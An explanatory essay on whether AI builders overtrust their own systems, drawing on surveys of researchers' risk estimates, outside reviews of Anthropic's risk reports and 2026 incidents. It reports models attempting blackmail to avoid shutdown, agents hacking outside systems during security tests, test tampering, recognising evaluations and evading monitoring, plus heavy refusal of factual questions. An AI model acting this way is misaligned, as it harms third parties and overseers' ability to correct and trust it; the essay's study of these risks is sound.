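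The shuttles' earlier successes should have reassured NASA's managers very little. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it was almost 100%. So the 24 successes were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', while the one loss was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. By the time the programme ended, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

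An AI company could lower its standards in a similar way. Suppose a model tampers with its own tests in one in 1,000 runs, and the staff catch it every time. After a year, they may treat tampering as a known quirk and raise the acceptable rate to one in 500, even though they have learned only that their checks catch the kinds of tampering they know about.

According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some of their work while they investigated the July 2026 hacks, which suggests that they did not at first consider the hacks normal. But OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. If it had fixed the problems by then, it was right to continue. This would be normalisation only if the company had relaxed its standards to do so.

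*Challenger* is also weak evidence that builders in general trust their own systems too much. The engineers who gave the higher estimates of the risk were builders too, and they were roughly right. The lower estimates came from the people who managed them. This resembles what sociologists call the certainty trough, a pattern in which confidence is highest at some distance from the technical work. At Anthropic the pattern may be reversed, since Marks said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Feynman was also unsure whether NASA's managers believed their figure or used it to impress others. Investigators study organisations that have had disasters, so similar habits may be common in organisations that never have one.

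Employees can resist this drift by telling people outside the company about it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI, which Burga (2024) describes in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. A California law in force since January 2026 makes speaking up less legally risky by protecting whistleblowers at large AI developers. It also requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

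Whistleblower protection works best when somebody still recognises the danger. An employee who has come to see tampering as a quirk won't think there is anything to report. Reporting rules can help if they define an incident in advance, so that staff must report every case, however familiar such cases have become.

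## What do AI researchers' own estimates of risk show?

Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm, but the typical researcher sees about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and so does not fully trust the technology. These answers are only indirect evidence of how much builders trust their own systems, because most of the researchers work at universities and they were estimating the risk from AI in general.

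### A one-in-20 chance of catastrophe

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research organisation. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in October 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very high figures.

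Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Nearly everyone also answered one of three more direct questions, which the researchers assigned at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the wording. The broadest question was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another added "within the next 100 years", and the last was about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

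| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The question about control is the most relevant to builders' trust because it leaves out disasters in which an obedient AI serves a malicious owner.

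### How much the wording matters

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The medians of 10% for the first and 5% for the second seem to contradict this, but the two groups gave more similar answers than the medians suggest. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give at least 10%. The share who did so differed by only four percentage points between the groups, which could be due to chance.

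Wording had a much bigger effect on forecasts of when AI would arrive. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a given chance of beating people at every task, while others gave the chance for a given year. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every *task* by 2047 but not every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

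Estimates of extinction risk can be even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who gave the tiny estimates had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

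AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant a risk as small as one in a million. Someone who believed that and wanted to enter a whole number would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher estimates, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions. They may have thought about the subject because they were already worried, but thinking about it more at least didn't lead them to a tiny number.

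The 5% is better treated as a sign that researchers take the risk seriously than as a measurement of it. It is too imprecise for someone deciding whether to build or pause. In the earlier example of a builder and one rival, the right choice depended on whether the builder's own risk was 10% or 25%, and many of these researchers could probably have given either number if asked on a different day.

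The results also date from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and AI agents did little of the research at AI companies. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. In a similar survey of 524 researchers in 2019, the median was 2%. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and promised in the *FAQ* to publish the results.

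### Who answered and who didn't

AI Impacts emailed its survey to 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of the recipients took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern. Of those who responded, 58% put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among all researchers would be about 50%. If they were twice as likely, the share would be 41%, and the median estimate among all researchers would be below 5%.

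The organisation tried to prevent this by paying participants $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part out of fear, and they also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

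That is good evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the result, but it doesn't rule out that sceptics stayed away. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, but only 12 did. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as pressure to slow AI down.

People who worked in industry were underrepresented, only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Correcting for this would hardly change the median risk estimate, because it was 5% in both industry and academia, for both extremely bad outcomes and extinction. Industry researchers were a little more hopeful about the benefits, giving a median 30% chance of a future that is good on balance, compared with 25% in academia.

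Industry researchers did not give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe, as they might have if building AI made people complacent. But industry includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model, so a strong bias among a few hundred people at the leading companies could easily fail to show up in an industry-wide average.

### A main worry and a probability

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024, which seems at first to contradict this evidence. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% of the 3,718 who answered named existential risk, and another 4.0% mentioned aligning or controlling AI. More common answers were malicious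 use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

Researchers can take the risk of extinction seriously without naming it as their main worry, so Karanam, one member of the team, goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by saying the survey suggests they are not concerned. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but 97 of them worry more about something more likely or more immediate, such as fake news or job losses. Only three will name extinction as their main worry. The 87% doesn't conflict with a 5% risk either, because people can expect a technology to be good on balance and still think it might go terribly wrong. That figure also includes people who think the risks are as large as the benefits.

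The two surveys are slightly in tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than almost any other harm on the list could cause. A researcher who believed that figure and ranked worries by expected deaths would name extinction. Apparently, most researchers either rank their worries differently or don't hold the 5% very firmly and gave it only because they were asked for a number.

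Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied their concerns are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a much lower response rate, with no reported check on whether respondents were typical. O'Donovan and colleagues give a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of the 99,516 invited.

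The London team's open question doesn't suggest extinction to respondents, but it misses their second-biggest worry, which could be almost as strong as the first. The probabilities, though imprecise, are more useful for judging whether researchers trust advanced AI.

### Fear of people and fear of machines

Both surveys contain hints of Harari's paradox, that people distrust other people more than machines. The London researchers' most common worries were about people using AI badly. In the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents said dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Both concerns ranked above a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

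These answers mix how likely something is with how bad it would be, so they don't measure distrust directly. The people they concern are also usually not competitors. In the London survey, 3.9% of answers mentioned the concentration of power and 2.1% criticised big technology companies, but only 0.2% mentioned international competition or conflict. Fear of a ruthless rival may be common among AI leaders, but it doesn't seem to be most researchers' main worry.

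In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The question assumed that any change in speed would affect every project equally, so slowing down would not put anyone behind a rival. Only 35% chose a slower pace, while 27% preferred the current one and 39% wanted to go faster. The leaders Harari spoke to said they would prefer to go more slowly if their competitors did too, but many of these researchers evidently wanted faster progress for reasons other than competition. Opinions may have changed since then, as the employees' petition and the chief executives' statements in 2026 suggest.

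The London survey also found that 51% of researchers considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, and that these researchers were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits the argument that someone will build it anyway, but enthusiasm for AI could equally explain both opinions. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable), so support for rapid development can coexist with fear of the result.

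### Forecasters, safety leaders and the public

Other groups have given very different estimates. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked experts in several fields about AI, along with 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In February 2026, 59 people gave estimates before attending a summit on existential risk for leaders in AI safety and related fields.

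| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

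The safety leaders' median is about 66 times the superforecasters', but much of the difference may come from the two groups being asked different questions. Disempowerment is a broader outcome than extinction, and some of the safety leaders thought it much more likely. The safety leaders' question also covered any cause, not just AI. The superforecasters answered before most people had used a chatbot.

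Selection also almost guaranteed a high average among safety leaders, because people organise their careers around preventing a catastrophe when they think it is fairly likely. Even so, their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Superforecasters have a better claim to general accuracy, but they earned their reputation on questions whose answers could be known within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

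Members of the public are more pessimistic than researchers about AI in general. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey in Britain, in which 28% of adults thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 57% thought the benefits were at least as large. Of the British adults, 36% said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a similar gap between American experts and the public in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin.

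The public's fears are mostly about everyday life. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 64% said they feared people would lose their jobs to AI, while 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. A researcher's 5% risk estimate and an office worker's fear of unemployment concern different dangers, so comparing them can't show which person trusts AI more.

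In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. This is the clearest sign in either survey that working at a company is associated with more confidence in AI. But a researcher could think the public worries too much and still worry a great deal about dangers the public hasn't noticed.

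### What Anthropic's staff expect

Few surveys single out the staff of a frontier AI company. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with American adults. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part in August 2026.

Staff and the public had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations for 2030. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

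These results show strong confidence in what AI will be able to do, which Mayer and colleagues would call a belief about ability. The main findings don't cover whether employees think a Nobel-level system would be safe. Expecting such rapid progress could make someone trust AI less, because a more capable system would do more damage if its goals were wrong. The employees who told Axios that smarter models would be able to trick them were afraid for this reason.

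The results also don't prove that building AI makes people more confident in its progress. People who already expect AI to transform the world have more reason to join Anthropic. Its staff also see unreleased models, so some of their confidence may rest on evidence that the public doesn't have.

### The certainty trough

NASA's estimates of the shuttle's risk resembled the certainty trough, a pattern described by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance. In his theory, the people who produce a technology know its weaknesses and are fairly uncertain about it. People one step away, who are committed to the technology but don't do the technical work, are more certain. Outsiders who distrust the institutions behind it, or who prefer a different technology, are also uncertain. The trough is the dip that the middle group forms on a graph of uncertainty against distance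 from the technical work.

If AI follows this pattern, the engineers who train and test models should have more doubts than the managers, investors and customers who rely on their work. Who decides whether to release a model would then matter a great deal, because a company with many sceptical engineers could still act confidently if others made the decision.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports a related idea, that "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Their results are weak evidence for this. The survey found that researchers have many different concerns, but each researcher could still be sure of their own. The British public is further from AI than the researchers and much less enthusiastic about it. That could fit MacKenzie's description of outsiders as distrustful, but it doesn't fit a simple rule that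 confidence grows with distance.

They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. This seems closer to the mixed feelings MacKenzie would expect of people who know a technology well. But it doesn't show that the scientists are uncertain, because someone can be completely certain that AI will bring both great benefits and great harm.

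Comparing industry with academia doesn't settle whether the theory is right. Both groups gave a median estimate of 5%, which shows no trough. The company researchers who said the public worries too much are evidence against the theory if they train the models themselves, but evidence for it if most of them apply models that other people trained. The surveys didn't record which kind of work they do, so either reading is possible.

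A better test would measure how certain each person is as well as how worried. Two researchers might both give extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, but one might put the remaining 95% on a future that is good on balance while the other spreads it evenly over the four remaining outcomes. The second researcher is far less certain about what will happen, and MacKenzie's theory predicts that this kind of answer will be more common among producers. Grace and colleagues have released their anonymised data, so somebody could at least compare industry and academic researchers in this way.

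### AI in general and one's own AI

Neither of the two large surveys of researchers reports what people think of systems they built themselves. An estimate of the risk from AI in general doesn't show how much more someone trusts their own system than other people's. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligent AI, and the head of each puts the risk of disaster at 2% for their own AI and 12% for each of the others. Each would then estimate the risk from AI in general at (2 + 4 × 12) / 5, or 10%. Leaders who put the risk at 10% for every company's AI, including their own, would give the same estimate.

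The surveys are better evidence of whether researchers thought anyone was close to making advanced AI trustworthy. In 2023, 61% thought it unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Grace and colleagues also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI might do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI.

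A builder who expects its own superintelligent AI to be safe must therefore either think the problem is easier than much of the field does or believe that its own company will be unusually good at solving it. Brockman took the second view in 2018. He could have been right about his company, but if five builders each believe theirs is the safest, at most one of them is correct.

A survey could measure this belief directly by asking employees at each leading company how likely their own company's AI, and each rival's, would be to escape human control. If staff at every company rated their own system the least risky, we would know that some of them were wrong without waiting for a disaster. An outside organisation should run the survey and keep the answers anonymous, because employees may hesitate to tell their employer that a competitor's AI is safer.

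## How have builders' judgements of their own systems held up?

Builders have both underestimated and overestimated AI. It solved some hard problems much sooner than researchers in 2023 expected, but programmers have overestimated how much it helped them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to correct their judgements of their own models' safety, usually because the models were less safe than they had thought, although OpenAI has predicted its models' everyday behaviour fairly well.

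### Milestones that came early

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and also about when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chose to. For each task, the researchers combined about 250 people's answers into one forecast.

Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the other six was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics "without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million reward. According to a chart in the survey's appendix, respondents did not give this task an even chance of being feasible until after 2047, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of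 beating people at every task.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day the community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof came more than 20 years before the survey's 50% date.

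The Riemann hypothesis result doesn't quite fit the survey's wording, because Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A second result fits better. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample that the company's researchers then confirmed (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, December 2026).

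AI has also corrected people who study AI safety. The Alignment Research Center looks for ways to estimate a program's average output by analysing how the program works, instead of running it on random inputs. Its researchers had conjectured that some such method can always beat random sampling by a certain margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases where they found a method that does, and one where an internal OpenAI model found that no method can.

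One early success doesn't prove that a forecast was biased. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. If they spread their forecast for the mathematics problem over the years in a similar way, they would also have given a solution this soon a roughly 10% chance. A fair assessment would have to cover all 39 tasks, including physical ones such as folding laundry and wiring a house, where AI may have done less well.

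Researchers' forecasts have also moved in both directions. Respondents in the later surveys expected 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 respondents had expected. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Most respondents had never worked on a frontier model, so forecasts inside the leading companies may have been better.

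### Why underestimating AI is dangerous

Builders often argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. When they rely on that argument, underrating the model's ability makes them trust it too much, although the same mistake would make them trust it too little when deciding whether to let it write code.

Suppose a builder thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model would try to evade monitoring and a 5% chance that it could. If the two are independent, the risk that the model evades monitoring is 1%. If the chance that it could is really 50%, the risk is 10%, even though the builder was right about how likely the model was to try.

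Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research, and builders have been too hopeful about that research. In 2018 Brockman claimed that OpenAI was on course to broadly solve safety within three years, one of the few such predictions with a date. By Marks's account, nobody had broadly solved it by September 2026. Brockman was writing to one of OpenAI's main donors and may have sounded surer than he was.

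### Feeling faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has made the clearest measurement of how well people judge AI's help. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.

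The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

These programmers used AI but hadn't built it, so creator bias can't explain their mistake. Finishing the work didn't correct that mistake, because they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. An AI engineer who feels that Claude or ChatGPT has doubled her output can't make that comparison either.

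The slowdown finding may already be out of date. In newer data from METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), programmers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The true saving was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the tasks on which it would have helped most.

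Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions. Employees who used an earlier Claude model heavily reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three, according to company figures discussed in a LessWrong thread that wunan started. One participant in the thread cited METR's trial as a reason to disbelieve these reports.

By the middle of 2026, a doubling of output was easier to believe. Anthropic said its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed a line of the new code was worth as much as a line of the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If he is right, people who reported a doubling could have been badly wrong in 2025 and about right a year later, even if their judgement had not improved.

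### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several judgements of how dangerous its own models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its builder didn't intend.) Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though the company thought the evidence might still support "very low".

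METR has reviewed these reports and mostly agreed with their conclusions while criticising their arguments. In March, METR (2026) assessed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about the possibility that models recognise alignment tests. By August, Anthropic itself listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the claim because later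 tests suggested that the model couldn't automate important areas of research, and nobody had reported seeing it do so.

Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but its stated reasons weren't good enough. This is the difference Baltes and colleagues describe between well-grounded and justified trust. A company that reaches correct conclusions from weak evidence may not stay right as its models improve.

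In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's models as of July. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

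If the models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, that safety will disappear as they improve. Even if Anthropic's low estimate for July is correct, it is little evidence about the next model. It is also a poor reason to trust a superintelligent system, which would by definition have the abilities these models lack.

METR's November reviews suggest that those abilities were growing faster than Anthropic had reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that the August report had understated this acceleration. METR agreed that the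 July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Here a frontier builder misjudged its own models, erring in the same direction as the researchers did in their forecasts. The error was also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, though there is no evidence that this influenced the report. Acceleration is hard to judge, and METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

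Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It therefore accepted that research was speeding up, but did not agree that the July models had already met the threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". An earlier claim was also hard to check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a sudden improvement in Anthropic's models, quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. Anthropic said this was its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it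 was least able to substantiate in public. Fear of rivals therefore makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a builder is right to trust its own system.

### How independent is the reviewer?

The terms of a review affect how much weight its verdict deserves. For the October review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their own work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact or veto the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

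Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. The aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. The announcement followed Amodei's promise in September, and METR's November reviews drew on extensive non-public data.

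Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would probably count as conflicts of interest under the standards for financial auditors.

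The objection applies more strongly to METR's agreement with Anthropic than to METR's criticism. Friendly reviewers might accept too readily that the risk is low, but friendship wouldn't lead them to call a report far from adequate. METR also relies on Anthropic for access, which gives it another reason to be gentle.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. If builders always thought their own systems were safer, each company should have found the other's models less safe than its own.

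Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It was more worried about OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. In artificial scenarios, every model it studied from either company at least sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflicted. They did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini when users tried to talk them out of their safety rules. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

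Anthropic's researchers said publicly that they preferred a rival's model, o3, to their own on some measures, which is evidence against a strong creator bias. However, the testers knew whose model they were testing, and each company knew the other was about to publish. Each also knew its own models better, which could affect the results much as the authorship effect does.

The blackmail result is an example of a flaw shared by different companies' AIs. Such flaws weaken a company's case that its own AI is much safer than a rival's.

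### Incidents that builders did not expect

When OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company in July 2026, the incident caught OpenAI's officials "unawares", according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI said that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It had been too confident either that the agents wouldn't attempt such a hack or that the test environment would stop them.

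Yet a month before the incident, OpenAI had reported good results in predicting how its models would behave. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites the company's June 2026 study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, which used about 1.3 million conversations. The median prediction of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. If OpenAI predicted that a model would do something in 10 of every 100,000 messages, an error of that size would mean the true figure was about 7 or 15.

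That is quite accurate for an untested product, but the method couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur 1,000 times a day, and the simulation still couldn't measure it. The July incident also involved agents working on a security test, not a chatbot answering ordinary users. A builder could therefore judge common behaviour accurately but misjudge the rare behaviour that matters most for a catastrophe.

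OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) explains where each of the company's methods falls short. It discusses whether test results carry over to real use and whether models recognise that they are being tested.

Anthropic also found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The company had told Claude that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three such incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident in August.

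Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed a mistake that its own search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others, and the models could share a blind spot.

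Anthropic's explanation changed too. It wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company later backed away from this letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

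The letter to Congress is close to what creator bias would predict, because it blamed the model's surroundings and excused the model. The configuration error was real, but it explains only how Claude reached those systems, not why it carried on. Anthropic's August account, which the company published voluntarily, was less flattering to its model.

### Which judgements become public

Almost all these cases come from a small and unusual sample. A hacking incident is much more likely to make the news than a correct judgement that a model is safe to release. Suppose a company makes 200 safety judgements and 20 are wrong. If the public hears about 80% of the mistakes but only 5% of the correct judgements, it will hear of 16 mistakes and nine successes. The company would seem wrong nearly two thirds of the time, although its true error rate was 10%.

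Some mistakes never become public, so the bias runs in both directions. An overconfident company might not search its transcripts and so have no incidents to report. If Anthropic had stopped after its first search, probably nobody outside the company would have known about its fourth incident.

Companies that disclose more also look worse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, covers several of Anthropic's errors. The company had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions, and had graded models on their private reasoning, which can teach them to hide what they are thinking. Much of the evidence about builders' safety judgements concerns Anthropic because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR criticise them. A company that published nothing would leave no record to check, so its lack of known errors would not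 be a good reason to trust it more.

Builders' most important judgements, about the risk of catastrophe, can't be scored, because the absence of a catastrophe so far fits a fairly low risk about as well as a very low one. Anthropic also states many of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Its August report calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and says that other dangers are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%, and no result could show that either had misread it.

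Builders could make more of their judgements checkable by making smaller, numerical predictions. A company might predict what share of planted misbehaviour its monitors will catch, how often a new model will recognise that it is in a test, and how many serious incidents a search of its transcripts will find. Outsiders could score those predictions within months. A bad record would be a strong reason to doubt the company's judgement about superintelligence, though a good record wouldn't prove it right.
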